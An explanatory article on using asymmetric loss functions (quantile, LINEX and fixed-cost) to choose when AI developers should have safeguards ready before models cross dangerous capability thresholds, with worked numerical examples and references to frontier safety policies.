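# Asymmetric loss in forecasts of when AI will cross dangerous capability thresholds

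## What it means to be late or early about a dangerous capability

In statistics and decision theory, loss is asymmetric when errors in one direction are worse than equally large errors in the other. A traveller who reaches the airport an hour early wastes an hour, but one who arrives an hour late misses the flight, so sensible travellers allow extra time. Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities have the same structure. AI developers and governments need months to build safeguards against a capability such as helping people make biological weapons, and they have to start before anyone knows when a model will have it. If the safeguards come too late, the capability exists for a while without protection. Safeguards built too early cost money and hinder legitimate users while there is still little to protect against.

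Suppose forecasters on an AI company's safety team see a 50% chance that some model will give real help with making a biological weapon within 24 months. Neither one year nor four would surprise them much. The safeguards take 6 months to build, and the team judges each month of being late to be 19 times as bad as each month of being early. (The figures are invented, and the best target month depends heavily on the 19.) If the team plans to have its safeguards working by month 24, the middle of the forecast, it has a 50% chance of being late, so it should aim for an earlier month because it considers lateness so much worse.

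### Capability thresholds and the policies built on them

These forecasts estimate when AI will cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers usually set these levels by working backwards from a harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum ability a model would need for those routes to work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research as the most common areas of concern.

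Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at systems that can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher of the two cyberattack thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal.

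Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are advancing at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. The second test is demanding because it requires two years of growth in one. If effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

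The same debates also involve compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations. A risk threshold limits the danger itself, and *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a cap on how much a system may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *Issue Brief* that capabilities track danger more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than risk.

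The compromise makes forecasting harder, though. A developer knows roughly when it will pass a compute threshold, because it buys the chips and schedules the training run. It finds out about a capability by testing for it, sometimes well after the capability has appeared.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the central device as the "if-then commitment", in which the developer takes stated measures if a model reaches a stated level. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and nine set out conditions for halting a release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that laws including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require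 such policies.

Anthropic's safeguards at its biological threshold include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs), controls on who can get exemptions from them, and a continuing search for "jailbreaks", which are ways users get around a model's restrictions. At OpenAI's "High" thresholds for biology and cyberattack, safeguards against misuse must be in place before outside release. At "Critical", safeguards must already be in place during the model's development. A model can exist inside a company for weeks or months before release, and at the Critical level planners can't count that period as extra time to prepare safeguards.

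The link between threshold and safeguard can be looser than "if-then" suggests. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Developers also revise the thresholds, which can change a forecast date without any news about AI. In April, Anthropic (2026) reworded its automated-research threshold because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant overall progress in AI capabilities, which would probably double later, since twice the research input need not produce twice the progress. Two forecasters who agreed on everything about AI could have given different dates because they read the phrase differently. *OpenAI is rewriting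 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August 2026. A forecast should therefore state the exact wording and version of its threshold.

### The crossing date as a probability distribution

The crossing date is the date on which some model first has the capability, whether or not anyone has noticed. A company may announce a crossing after it happens or before. OpenAI wrote on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The crossing date may be earlier than both. Anthropic, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, declared its automated-research threshold met in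 November 2026 because of what it expected from future models.

Before the event, a forecaster can only give a probability distribution over the possible dates. The distribution in the example is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its spread of 0.7 is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Because e^0.7 is about 2, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the crossing falls between half the median and twice the median, or between months 12 and 48.

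This uncertainty is symmetric in ratios but not in months, since it extends 12 months before the central estimate and 24 months after it. That shape is reasonable for a waiting time, which cannot be negative but can last for years. It is still an assumption, and it applies only if no model has already crossed the threshold.

Because the distribution is skewed, the usual ways of summing it up in one date disagree. The mode is the single most likely date, where the curve peaks. The median has equal probability on each side, and the mean is the probability-weighted average. A quantile is the date before which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. For a lognormal distribution with median m and spread s, the formulas are short:

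- mode = m × e^(−s²)
- mean = m × e^(s²/2)
- quantile = m × e^(s × z), where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve (−1.645 for the 5% quantile)

With m = 24 and s = 0.7 they give these dates:

| Summary of the forecast | Month | Chance that the crossing comes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 7.6 | 5% |
| Mode | 14.7 | 24% |
| Median | 24.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 30.7 | 64% |
| 95% quantile | 75.9 | 95% |

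The most likely date and the expected date are 16 months apart here, though the terms can sound interchangeable. The expected date, or mean, is later because scenarios in which the crossing takes six or eight years pull it up. This also makes the mean sensitive to assumptions about late crossings. If the forecasters add a 10% chance that no model ever crosses the threshold and shrink the rest of the distribution to fit, the mean is no longer finite. The median moves from month 24 to about month 26.5, and the 5% quantile moves only from month 7.6 to 7.9. People who disagree strongly about the distant future can therefore still agree about the early quantiles, which is useful for a team whose main worry is an early crossing.

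### Which way an error points

"We underestimated it" is ambiguous when said about a forecast of dangerous capabilities, because a team that underestimates the speed of AI progress overestimates the time it has left. A team can avoid this ambiguity by comparing the readiness date, when the safeguards are working, with the crossing date, when AI crosses the dangerous capability threshold.

In a late error, AI progresses faster than the team expected and crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. In an early error, progress is slower than expected, so the safeguards are in force before anyone needs them. If the team in the example is ready in month 24, it is nine months late for a crossing in month 15 and sixteen months early for one in month 40.

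The team needs a lead time of 6 months between deciding to build the safeguards and having them, so it must decide by month 18 to be ready in month 24. Even if the team decides today, it cannot be ready before month 6, and the forecast gives about a 2.4% chance that the crossing comes sooner. Choosing a different planning date cannot remove this risk, but the team could reduce it by shortening the lead time, for example by building some components in advance.

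A developer could also hold its model back until the safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A late forecast then leads to a delay, which has its own drawbacks but leaves the public less exposed. Holding one model back does nothing about a competitor's model, though. Anthropic gives a version of this problem as its reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the world could become less safe.

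### Putting a cost on each error

A loss function assigns a cost to every combination of what someone planned and what then happened. The one in the example has two parts. Write R for the readiness date and T for the crossing date, both in months from now, and let a month of earliness cost 1 unit:

- if R is later than T, loss = 19 × (R − T)
- if R is earlier than T, loss = T − R

The loss function penalizes each month of lateness 19 times as heavily as each month of earliness. Being six months late incurs a loss of 114 units, while being six months early incurs a loss of 6. The function also assumes that the twelfth month of lateness is as bad as the first, which may well not hold in practice.

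A symmetric loss function assigns the same loss to late and early forecasts that miss by the same amount. In the example, using one means judging a month in which people can get a model's help with a biological weapon, with no safeguards in place, to be exactly as bad as a month of safeguards that nobody needed yet. A forecaster could defend that judgment, but it needs an argument, even if they chose symmetric loss to keep values out of the forecast.

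Even when six months late and six months early are equally bad, the best single date depends on how the loss grows with the size of the error. If the loss is proportional to the error, the best date is the median, month 24. If it grows with the square of the error, as in much of standard statistics, the best date is the mean, around month 31. If only a near-exact hit counts and all misses are equally bad, the best date is the mode, around month 15. These dates differ by up to more than a year, and a team that asks its forecasters for "just your best guess" doesn't know which one it is getting.

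Weighting late and early forecasts equally assumes that they do equal harm. The team may have chosen equal weights because it does not know the real harms, which is understandable but does not show that they are equal. For some safeguards, being early could even do more harm than being late. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. A heavy restriction imposed years too soon could do more harm than a light one that arrives a month late.

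The best planning date is a quantile of the forecast, and the ratio between the losses from being late and from being early determines which quantile. This ratio does not change what anybody should believe about AI progress, so the forecasters in the example should still report month 24 as the median, even if the team plans for a much earlier month.

### Reporting, keeping a buffer and acting

Planning for an earlier date than the median is easy to confuse with three other decisions that involve the same unequal costs.

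Forecasters can report the whole distribution, which requires no view about how harmful each error would be, or they can give a single date. A forecast is shaded if they move that date away from their central estimate because one error is worse than the other. If they shade the date without saying so, the planners may mistake it for the median and add their own caution, so the team counts the harm of lateness twice.

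Developers also choose how large a safety buffer to keep between the level of ability that sets off an alarm and the level that is dangerous. The faster models improve, the less time a given buffer provides. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A developer that tests less often, or whose models improve faster, needs a larger buffer for the same protection.

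The remaining decision is where to set the trigger point, the evidence or probability at which a policy requires action. It can be well short of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule the capability out, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had it. A low trigger point brings false alarms, in which a developer imposes safeguards although the capability is neither present nor imminent. A high one lengthens the detection lag, the time between when a model crosses the threshold and when someone recognises it. During that time a team can be late without knowing it, even if its forecast was good.

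## From a cost ratio to a planning date

A team can find its best readiness date by considering the effect of postponing it by one month. The delay avoids a month of unneeded safeguards if the crossing comes after the planned date, but adds a month without protection if the crossing comes before it. Postponing is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected harm.

Write r for the readiness date and F(r) for the probability that AI crosses the threshold before r. The saving arrives with probability 1 − F(r) and the harm with probability F(r), so the two balance when

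F(r) × late cost = (1 − F(r)) × early cost

which rearranges to

F(r) = early cost / (early cost + late cost)

In the example, each month of lateness adds 19 units of loss and each month of earliness adds 1, so the right-hand side is 1/20. The best readiness date is therefore the 5% quantile, month 7.6. Delaying readiness by another month from there would add 5% × 19 = 0.95 units of expected loss from lateness and remove 95% × 1 = 0.95 units from earliness. At month 12, where the chance of an earlier crossing is 16%, another month of delay would add about 3.1 units and remove 0.84, so a team planning for month 12 should choose an earlier date.

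The proof takes only a little calculus. With T for the crossing date and E for an average over the forecast, the expected loss is

late cost × E[max(r − T, 0)] + early cost × E[max(T − r, 0)]

Setting r a month later adds a month of lateness in the scenarios where T is before r, so average lateness grows at the rate F(r). Average earliness shrinks at the rate 1 − F(r). The slope of the expected loss is therefore late cost × F(r) − early cost × (1 − F(r)). The slope starts negative and rises with r, because F does, and the expected loss is lowest where the slope reaches zero. This argument doesn't require a lognormal forecast, and the best r depends only on the ratio of the two costs, not their sizes, for a given forecast.

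### The newsvendor and other ancestors of the rule

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. If she pays 95 cents for a paper and sells it for a dollar, she loses 95 cents on each unsold copy and 5 cents on each missed sale. The ratio is again 19 to 1, so she should buy few enough papers that there is a 5% chance of demand falling short of her stock. Francis Edgeworth reasoned similarly in 1888 about how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals.

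Statisticians call the two-slope loss function "quantile loss" because the forecast that minimises its average is a quantile. The econometrician Clive Granger brought it into forecasting in a 1969 paper, reprinted as *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (Granger, 2001). He argued that real costs in economics and management are often asymmetric, and suggested allowing for this by adding a constant to the ordinary forecast, a method he called useful although suboptimal.

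Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derived the quantile rule in the form used here and showed that a constant correction falls short because the right correction depends on the forecast's uncertainty, which changes over time. A team that always subtracted 16.4 months from its median would get month 7.6 today. If the median later fell to month 12 with the same proportional spread, subtracting 16.4 months would give a date more than four months in the past, whereas the 5% quantile would be month 3.8.

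Christoffersen and Diebold also point out that the rule takes little work to apply. Forecasters draw the cumulative probability curve, and planners read off the date at the required height. Planners can't do this without the curve. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that a forecast of the mean is best only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters should generally supply the whole distribution.

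People often don't follow the rule even when they know all the numbers. In experiments with the newsvendor problem, participants tend to order too close to expected demand. A planning team might similarly set its planning date too close to the middle of its forecast.

### Readiness dates for different cost ratios

The team has to estimate the 19, and other ratios give these dates for the same forecast:

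| Late cost / early cost | Chance of being late | Readiness date (month) | Latest decision date (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 10% | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| 19 | 5% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 99 | 1% | 4.7 | −1.3 |

The last column subtracts the 6 months it takes to build the safeguards. At 19 to 1, the team has about seven weeks to decide, even though its median forecast puts the crossing two years away. At 99 to 1, it should have started more than a month ago. Above a ratio of about 41 to 1, even an immediate start is later than ideal.

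If the team is ready at month 7.6, its safeguards will on average be in force for 23 months before the crossing, and its average lateness, counting cases with no lateness as zero, will be under three days. If it plans for the median, month 24, the safeguards will on average be early by 11 months and late by 4.6. Choosing the earlier date therefore adds 12 months of earliness on average and avoids four and a half months of lateness. This is a good trade if a month of lateness is 19 times as bad as a month of earliness, but a poor one if it is only twice as bad. At 19 to 1, the expected loss, measured in months of earliness, is about 25 at month 7.6 and 98 at month 24.

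Waiting for news delays the deadline only slightly. Suppose six months pass and the team somehow knows that no model has crossed the threshold. Ruling out the earliest scenarios moves the 5% quantile only one month later, to month 8.7. If the team had not already begun building its safeguards, it would need until month 12 to finish them.

A planner whose ideal date is already out of reach should still start at once. At 99 to 1, an immediate start has an expected loss of about 28 units, only 3% more than the unattainable optimum. Starting in three months raises it to 40 and starting in six months to 72. Beyond that, the planner has three ways to narrow the gap:

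- **Shorten the lead time.** If the team could build the safeguards in 4 months, the chance of a crossing before they are ready would fall from 2.4% to 0.5%. The 4.7-month date would be feasible, with about three weeks left to decide.
- **Use interim safeguards.** A cruder filter or tighter access controls might prevent 80% of the harm while the team builds the rest. A month without the full safeguards would then cost about 20 units instead of 99, and the full set would be due at month 7.5. The interim measures have costs of their own, and they do nothing about a crossing that happens before they are in place.
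- **Slow development.** To move the 1% quantile from month 4.7 to month 6, the whole forecast has to stretch by about 27%, which puts the median near month 31. One developer acting alone can't do this.

### When long delays are disproportionately bad

The two-slope loss treats every month of lateness as equally harmful, but each further month could do more harm than the last as more people learn to misuse a model and later models become more capable. The LINEX ("linear-exponential") loss, which the economist Hal Varian introduced in the 1970s and used for property tax assessment, allows for this growth. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (Dixit, Holan and Wikle, 2024) applies it to house prices.

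Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, writes the function so that it fits lateness directly. With r − T for the months of lateness, the loss is

b × (e^(a(r − T)) − a(r − T) − 1)

The number b sets the unit of cost and has no effect on the best date. The number a sets the asymmetry. When it is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially with lateness and almost in a straight line with earliness. At a = 0.2 per month, with b set to 1, the function gives these values:

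| Size of the error | Loss if late | Loss if early | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.021 | 0.019 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 7.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 24 months | 116 | 3.8 | 30 |

The cost ratio depends on how long the error is. Small errors are almost equally bad whether the forecast is too early or too late, and the asymmetry becomes severe only when the error is long.

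To find the best date, take the average of the loss over the forecast:

b × (e^(ar) × E[e^(−aT)] − a(r − E[T]) − 1)

Its slope with respect to r is ab × (e^(ar) × E[e^(−aT)] − 1), which is zero when e^(ar) × E[e^(−aT)] = 1. Taking logarithms gives

r = −(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aT)]

The average inside the logarithm gives most weight to early crossings, because e^(−aT) shrinks quickly as T grows. A crossing in month 5 counts about 20 times as much as an equally likely crossing in month 20.

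For a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, the formula becomes very simple. If the crossing date has mean μ and variance v, then E[e^(−aT)] = e^(−aμ + a²v/2), and therefore

r = μ − a × v/2

If the forecast has a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 8, the variance is 64, and with a = 0.2 the best date is 24 − 0.2 × 64/2 = 17.6 months. A normal distribution is only an approximation for a waiting time, since it gives a small probability (0.13% here) that the crossing has already happened. This matters little at a = 0.2, but at a = 0.75 the formula gives month 0, and for larger values it gives dates before today. The general formula can't give a past date if the forecast contains only future dates.

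When a is close to zero, LINEX loss is nearly squared error, and the best date approaches the mean. With the lognormal forecast, a planner using LINEX loss therefore starts at the mean, month 31, and moves the date earlier, while a planner using quantile loss starts at the median, month 24.

### A fixed cost for being late at all

Some harms depend on whether safeguards are late but hardly at all on how late. If someone uses an unprotected model to obtain a working weapon design and publishes it, safeguards that arrive a week later can't undo the publication. A simple model of this assigns a fixed cost K if the crossing comes before the team is ready, and keeps the usual cost for each month the team is ready early.

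The choice then depends on the hazard rate, the chance per month that the crossing happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In symbols it is h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where f is the probability density of the crossing date. As long as no crossing has occurred, postponing readiness by a short time dt saves early cost × dt for certain and risks K with probability h(r) × dt. The saving and the risk are equal when

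h(r) = early cost / K

*The Virtues of Hesitation* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2015) studies precautions of this kind, where delay brings a sure benefit but risks a loss. It shows that the best time to act is when the hazard rate is high enough and still rising. If the rate were falling at that point, acting then would be worse than acting slightly earlier or later, because the safeguards would arrive just after the danger had been greatest, as it was fading.

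If K is worth 100 months of earliness, readiness is due when the hazard rate first reaches 1% a month. In the lognormal forecast, the rate is 0.2% in month 3, 0.9% in month 5 and 2.9% in month 10, and it reaches 1% at about month 5.1. A team with a lead time of 6 months is therefore already almost a month behind. Because the team has to start building before the rate reaches 1%, it has to predict when that will happen.

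Maintenance engineers use a closely related rule to decide when to replace a part that might fail. Aven and Dekker (1997), in *A useful framework for optimal replacement models*, multiply the cost of a failure by the hazard rate and recommend replacing the part once that product exceeds the lowest achievable average running cost. They use an average because each new part starts the cycle again, which does not happen with a capability threshold.

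A rule that looks only one instant ahead can go wrong if waiting later becomes the better choice again. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop a process, looking one step ahead is generally enough if, once stopping looks better than continuing, it also looks better at every later time. The lognormal forecast doesn't quite satisfy this condition, because its hazard rate peaks at 4.8% around month 29 and eventually declines, although it takes about 60 years to fall below 1% again. The total expected loss is therefore worth checking. It is about 27 units if the team is ready at month 5.1 and 100 if it never builds the safeguards.

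The check matters more when K is small. If the loss from being late were less than the loss from being about 22 months early, never building the safeguards would be the plan with the lowest loss. Under this loss function, a team also has no reason to hurry once a crossing has happened, because the team has already incurred the whole loss. This makes a purely fixed loss hard to defend for most capabilities. Charging 100 units for being late, plus 19 for each month of lateness, avoids the problem and puts readiness at month 4.7.

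### Comparing the three answers

The dates 7.6, 17.6 and 5.1 are not directly comparable, because the LINEX calculation used a narrower, normal forecast. Applying each loss function to both forecasts separates the two influences:

| Loss function | Lognormal, median 24, spread 0.7 | Normal, mean 24, standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 for each month | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| LINEX, a = 0.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
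| Fixed cost of 100 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

Changing the loss function moves the date by eight to ten months, while changing the forecast moves it by two to four and a half. The LINEX dates are the latest of the three because, at a = 0.2, being a year late is only five times as bad as being a year early, and the ratio exceeds 19 only for errors of more than a year and a half. With a = 0.5, the normal forecast would give month 8. The fixed cost gives the earliest dates because even one day of lateness incurs all of it.

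An attempt in house-price prediction, a much simpler field, suggests that planners would find it hard to settle the shape of the loss by asking people how bad various errors would be. In *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Cain and Janssen (1995) questioned an estate agent at length about the losses from over- and underestimating a house's selling price. They fitted three loss functions to the same answers: a two-slope function, a squared-error function with a different weight on each side, and LINEX. The fitted weights implied that overestimates were about 1.5 times as costly as underestimates in the two-slope case and 1.4 times in the squared case.

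For a typical prediction error of about $8,500, those fits imply lowering the estimate by roughly $2,100 with the two-slope loss, $1,200 with the squared loss and $800 with LINEX. One person's judgments about ordinary house sales thus gave corrections that differ by a factor of more than two. Nobody has comparable experience of unprotected biological capabilities, so a team should probably calculate its date under more than one shape and check whether the differences affect what it does next. They do in the example, where the lognormal LINEX date leaves more than nine months before the team has to decide, the 19-to-1 date leaves seven weeks, and the fixed-cost date leaves no time.

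### Why more uncertainty brings the date forward

When being late causes more loss than being early, greater uncertainty in the forecast is a reason to plan for an earlier date, though teams sometimes treat it as a reason to wait until the picture is clearer. A wider forecast adds scenarios in which the crossing comes sooner and others in which it comes later. Because each month the team is late adds 19 units of loss and each month it is early adds only 1, the team can reduce its expected loss by moving its date earlier.

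How far the date moves depends on the loss function. Cain and Janssen show that, for normal forecasts, the correction is proportional to the standard deviation under the two-slope loss and to the variance under LINEX. If the standard deviation rises from 8 months to 12 while the mean stays at month 24, the 19-to-1 date moves from month 10.8 to month 4.3, and the LINEX date moves from month 17.6 to month 9.6. The LINEX correction increases from 6.4 months to 14.4 because the variance more than doubles.

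If being a month early were as bad as being a month late, the best planning date would stay at the median, however wide the forecast is. If being early were worse, more uncertainty would move the best date later.

Planners can measure the value of a narrower forecast in months. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, research that cut the lognormal spread from 0.7 to 0.5 without moving the median would let the team plan for month 10.5 instead of month 7.6. The research might also move the median, and the team can't know in advance in which direction.

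### How far mistakes in the inputs move the date

A team can misjudge the cost ratio without changing its plan much. Doubling the ratio from 19 to 38 brings the date forward from month 7.6 to month 6.1, and halving it to 9.5 moves the date back to month 9.6. Multiplying the original ratio of 19 by five brings the date forward by only about three months. If a safety team and a product team disagree by a factor of two over the harm of being late, their planning dates differ by about six to eight weeks.

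The expected loss changes even less, because it is nearly flat around its minimum. If the true ratio is 19, planning for month 4.7 or month 9.8 raises the expected loss by about 5%. With larger errors, underestimating the ratio is worse than overestimating it. Planning for a ratio of 99 when it is really 19 raises the expected loss by 5%, while planning for 19 when it is really 99 raises it by almost 20%. Planners who can't choose between two plausible ratios therefore have reason to use the higher one.

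Errors in the forecast can move the planning date more than errors in the cost ratio. The date moves in proportion to the median, so a median of 18 months instead of 24 gives month 5.7, which the team can't meet. The spread matters just as much but gets less attention. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, a spread of 0.5 gives month 10.5 and a spread of 0.9 gives month 5.5. These dates are further apart than those from halving and doubling the cost ratio, yet two forecasters with these spreads would report the same median.

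The early tail of the forecast matters most when the cost ratio is high. Two alternative forecasts show how much it matters. One is a log-logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the lognormal but the same median and quartiles (months 15 and 38). The other keeps the original lognormal with 95% probability and adds a 5% chance of a sudden breakthrough, in which case the crossing is equally likely at any time in the next six months. The added 5% chance moves the median by only about one month, to month 22.9.

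| Late cost / early cost | Original forecast | Heavier tails, same quartiles | 5% chance of a sudden crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 19 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 99 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the three forecasts give dates within about two months of each other. At 99 to 1, the sudden-crossing scenario brings the date forward from month 4.7 to month 1.2. A 5% possibility that barely affects the median therefore removes three quarters of the available time. This means the people most worried about being late are relying on the part of the forecast with the least evidence. A team with a high cost ratio should spend less time debating whether the median is 20 months or 28, and more on whether the chance of a crossing in the next six months is 1%, 2% or 7%.

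## Estimating what each error costs, and to whom

The ratio of 19 to 1 has so far been an assumption. To estimate it, a team needs to know the loss from one month of lateness and the loss from one month of earliness. Both are hard to find, and they depend on whose losses the team counts.

### Building the ratio from its parts

The cost of a late error is the length of the exposure, times the added chance per month of a harmful event, times the size of the harm. Suppose the team in the example thinks that each month of unprotected access to a model with real biological ability adds 0.05% to the chance of a major attack, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, a round figure of the kind US regulators use, the attack would be a $1 trillion loss. If the safeguards would stop 80% of such attacks, each month without them costs

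0.05% × 80% × $1 trillion = $400 million

The sum excludes the other 20% of the risk because that risk remains whichever date the team picks. It should include later attacks that use a protocol obtained in an unprotected month, since someone who gets a working protocol then may not use it for two years. Exposure begins when people can use or steal the model, which may be some time after the crossing date.

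The cost of a month of earliness has four parts (these amounts are invented too):

| Cost of one month of earliness | $ million |
|---|---|
| Running the safeguards | 6 |
| Legitimate work that they block or slow down | 11 |
| Benefits, such as new drugs, that arrive later | 3 |
| Ground lost to less careful developers | 1 |
| Total | 21 |

Dividing 400 by 21 gives about 19.

The table omits the price of building the safeguards because the team pays it whichever date it chooses. Building a month sooner costs only a month's interest, which on $50 million at 6% a year is $250,000. The full price counts as a loss only if the safeguards turn out to be useless, because no model ever crosses the threshold or because they are obsolete by the time one does.

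The last item in the table is easy to overstate. If a customer leaves for an equally careful competitor, the company loses a sale but the public is no worse off. The public loses only if business or influence moves to a developer whose models do more harm.

### What expected-harm models supply and lack

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does the part of this calculation that covers late forecasts, using cyberattacks as the case. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and then adds up the differences. It scales the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model),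 because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as evidence of models' ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had done so. If the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the estimated added harm would be $67.9 billion a year, or about $5.7 billion a month.

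A team still needs to estimate the cost of being early. If safeguards removed nearly all of that harm and each month of earliness cost $300 million, the ratio of late to early costs would again be 19 to 1. The harm is proportional to the $500 billion figure, so the 90% interval for that figure alone gives ratios from 3.8 to 38. With the example's forecast, the planning date would range from month 13.6 at the lowest ratio to month 6.1 at the highest.

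The paper describes its inputs as illustrative and says which ones it lacks:

- **Defence.** The model ignores AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, where defensive AI could do the most good. If it cancelled three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
- **Access controls.** The release factors have no data behind them. Auditors would have to measure how often people fool identity checks, get round refusals, take over accounts or steal weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level, and the paper does not claim that any existing scheme does this.
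- **Attack volume.** The model treats extra attacks as a fraction of today's number. AI that attacks without human help could launch far more.
- **Overlap.** The model adds up types of attack as if they were separate, but criminals use stolen passwords to carry out ransomware attacks.

The missing defensive benefit affects both terms of the ratio. Defenders who can use an unprotected model reduce the harm of being late, and safeguards that hinder them increase the harm of being early.

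The same method produces no figure for biological weapons. The model divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each. AI has so far helped most with planning. If an attacker already had a 50% chance of planning well, perfect advice could at most double the overall chance of success. Raising the chance of formulating the agent from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten. Some stages offer more than one route, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting through.

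Nobody can check such numbers against experience, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. The paper therefore calls for expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, which are getting materials, formulating the agent and delivering it. Existing trials don't fully provide these estimates. Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, scored whole attack plans rather than separate stages, and found in 2024 that the language models of the day made no significant difference. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised experts' protocol scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, but outsiders can't repeat those trials. The 0.05% a month in the example would therefore have to come from judgment.

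### How other industries weigh harm against precaution

The nuclear and aviation industries have dealt with rare disasters for longer than the AI industry has. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* explains that UK safety regulation requires operators in a middle band of risk to keep adding precautions until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In effect, a dollar of harm weighs more than a dollar of precaution. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean three times the benefit, the example's 19 would become 57, and the planning date would move from month 7.6 to month 5.5, before the team can be ready.

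The paper also recommends a wider margin of safety for more serious and irreversible harms. A regulator that sets this margin is choosing how many false negatives (dangerous systems that pass as safe) to accept for each false positive, even if it never states the ratio.

Other industries' risk limits vary too widely to determine what the limit for AI should be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Shipping regulators tried to calculate a limit instead. They worked out how much benefit aviation delivers per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the result to ships. For AI, this method would leave out much of the benefit of scientific advances, which may never appear in a developer's revenue, and so would understate the benefits lost by adopting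 safeguards early.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon if it proves unnecessary, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have copied them, or bring back the victims of an attack. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. This is true even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

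Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. There is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and publication brings a benefit of 10 units, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and publication does 30 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average. If six months of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay reduced the benefit to 9 units, the developer could wait and publish only if the model is harmless. That plan is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units on average. Without the tests, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 units, less than publishing now.

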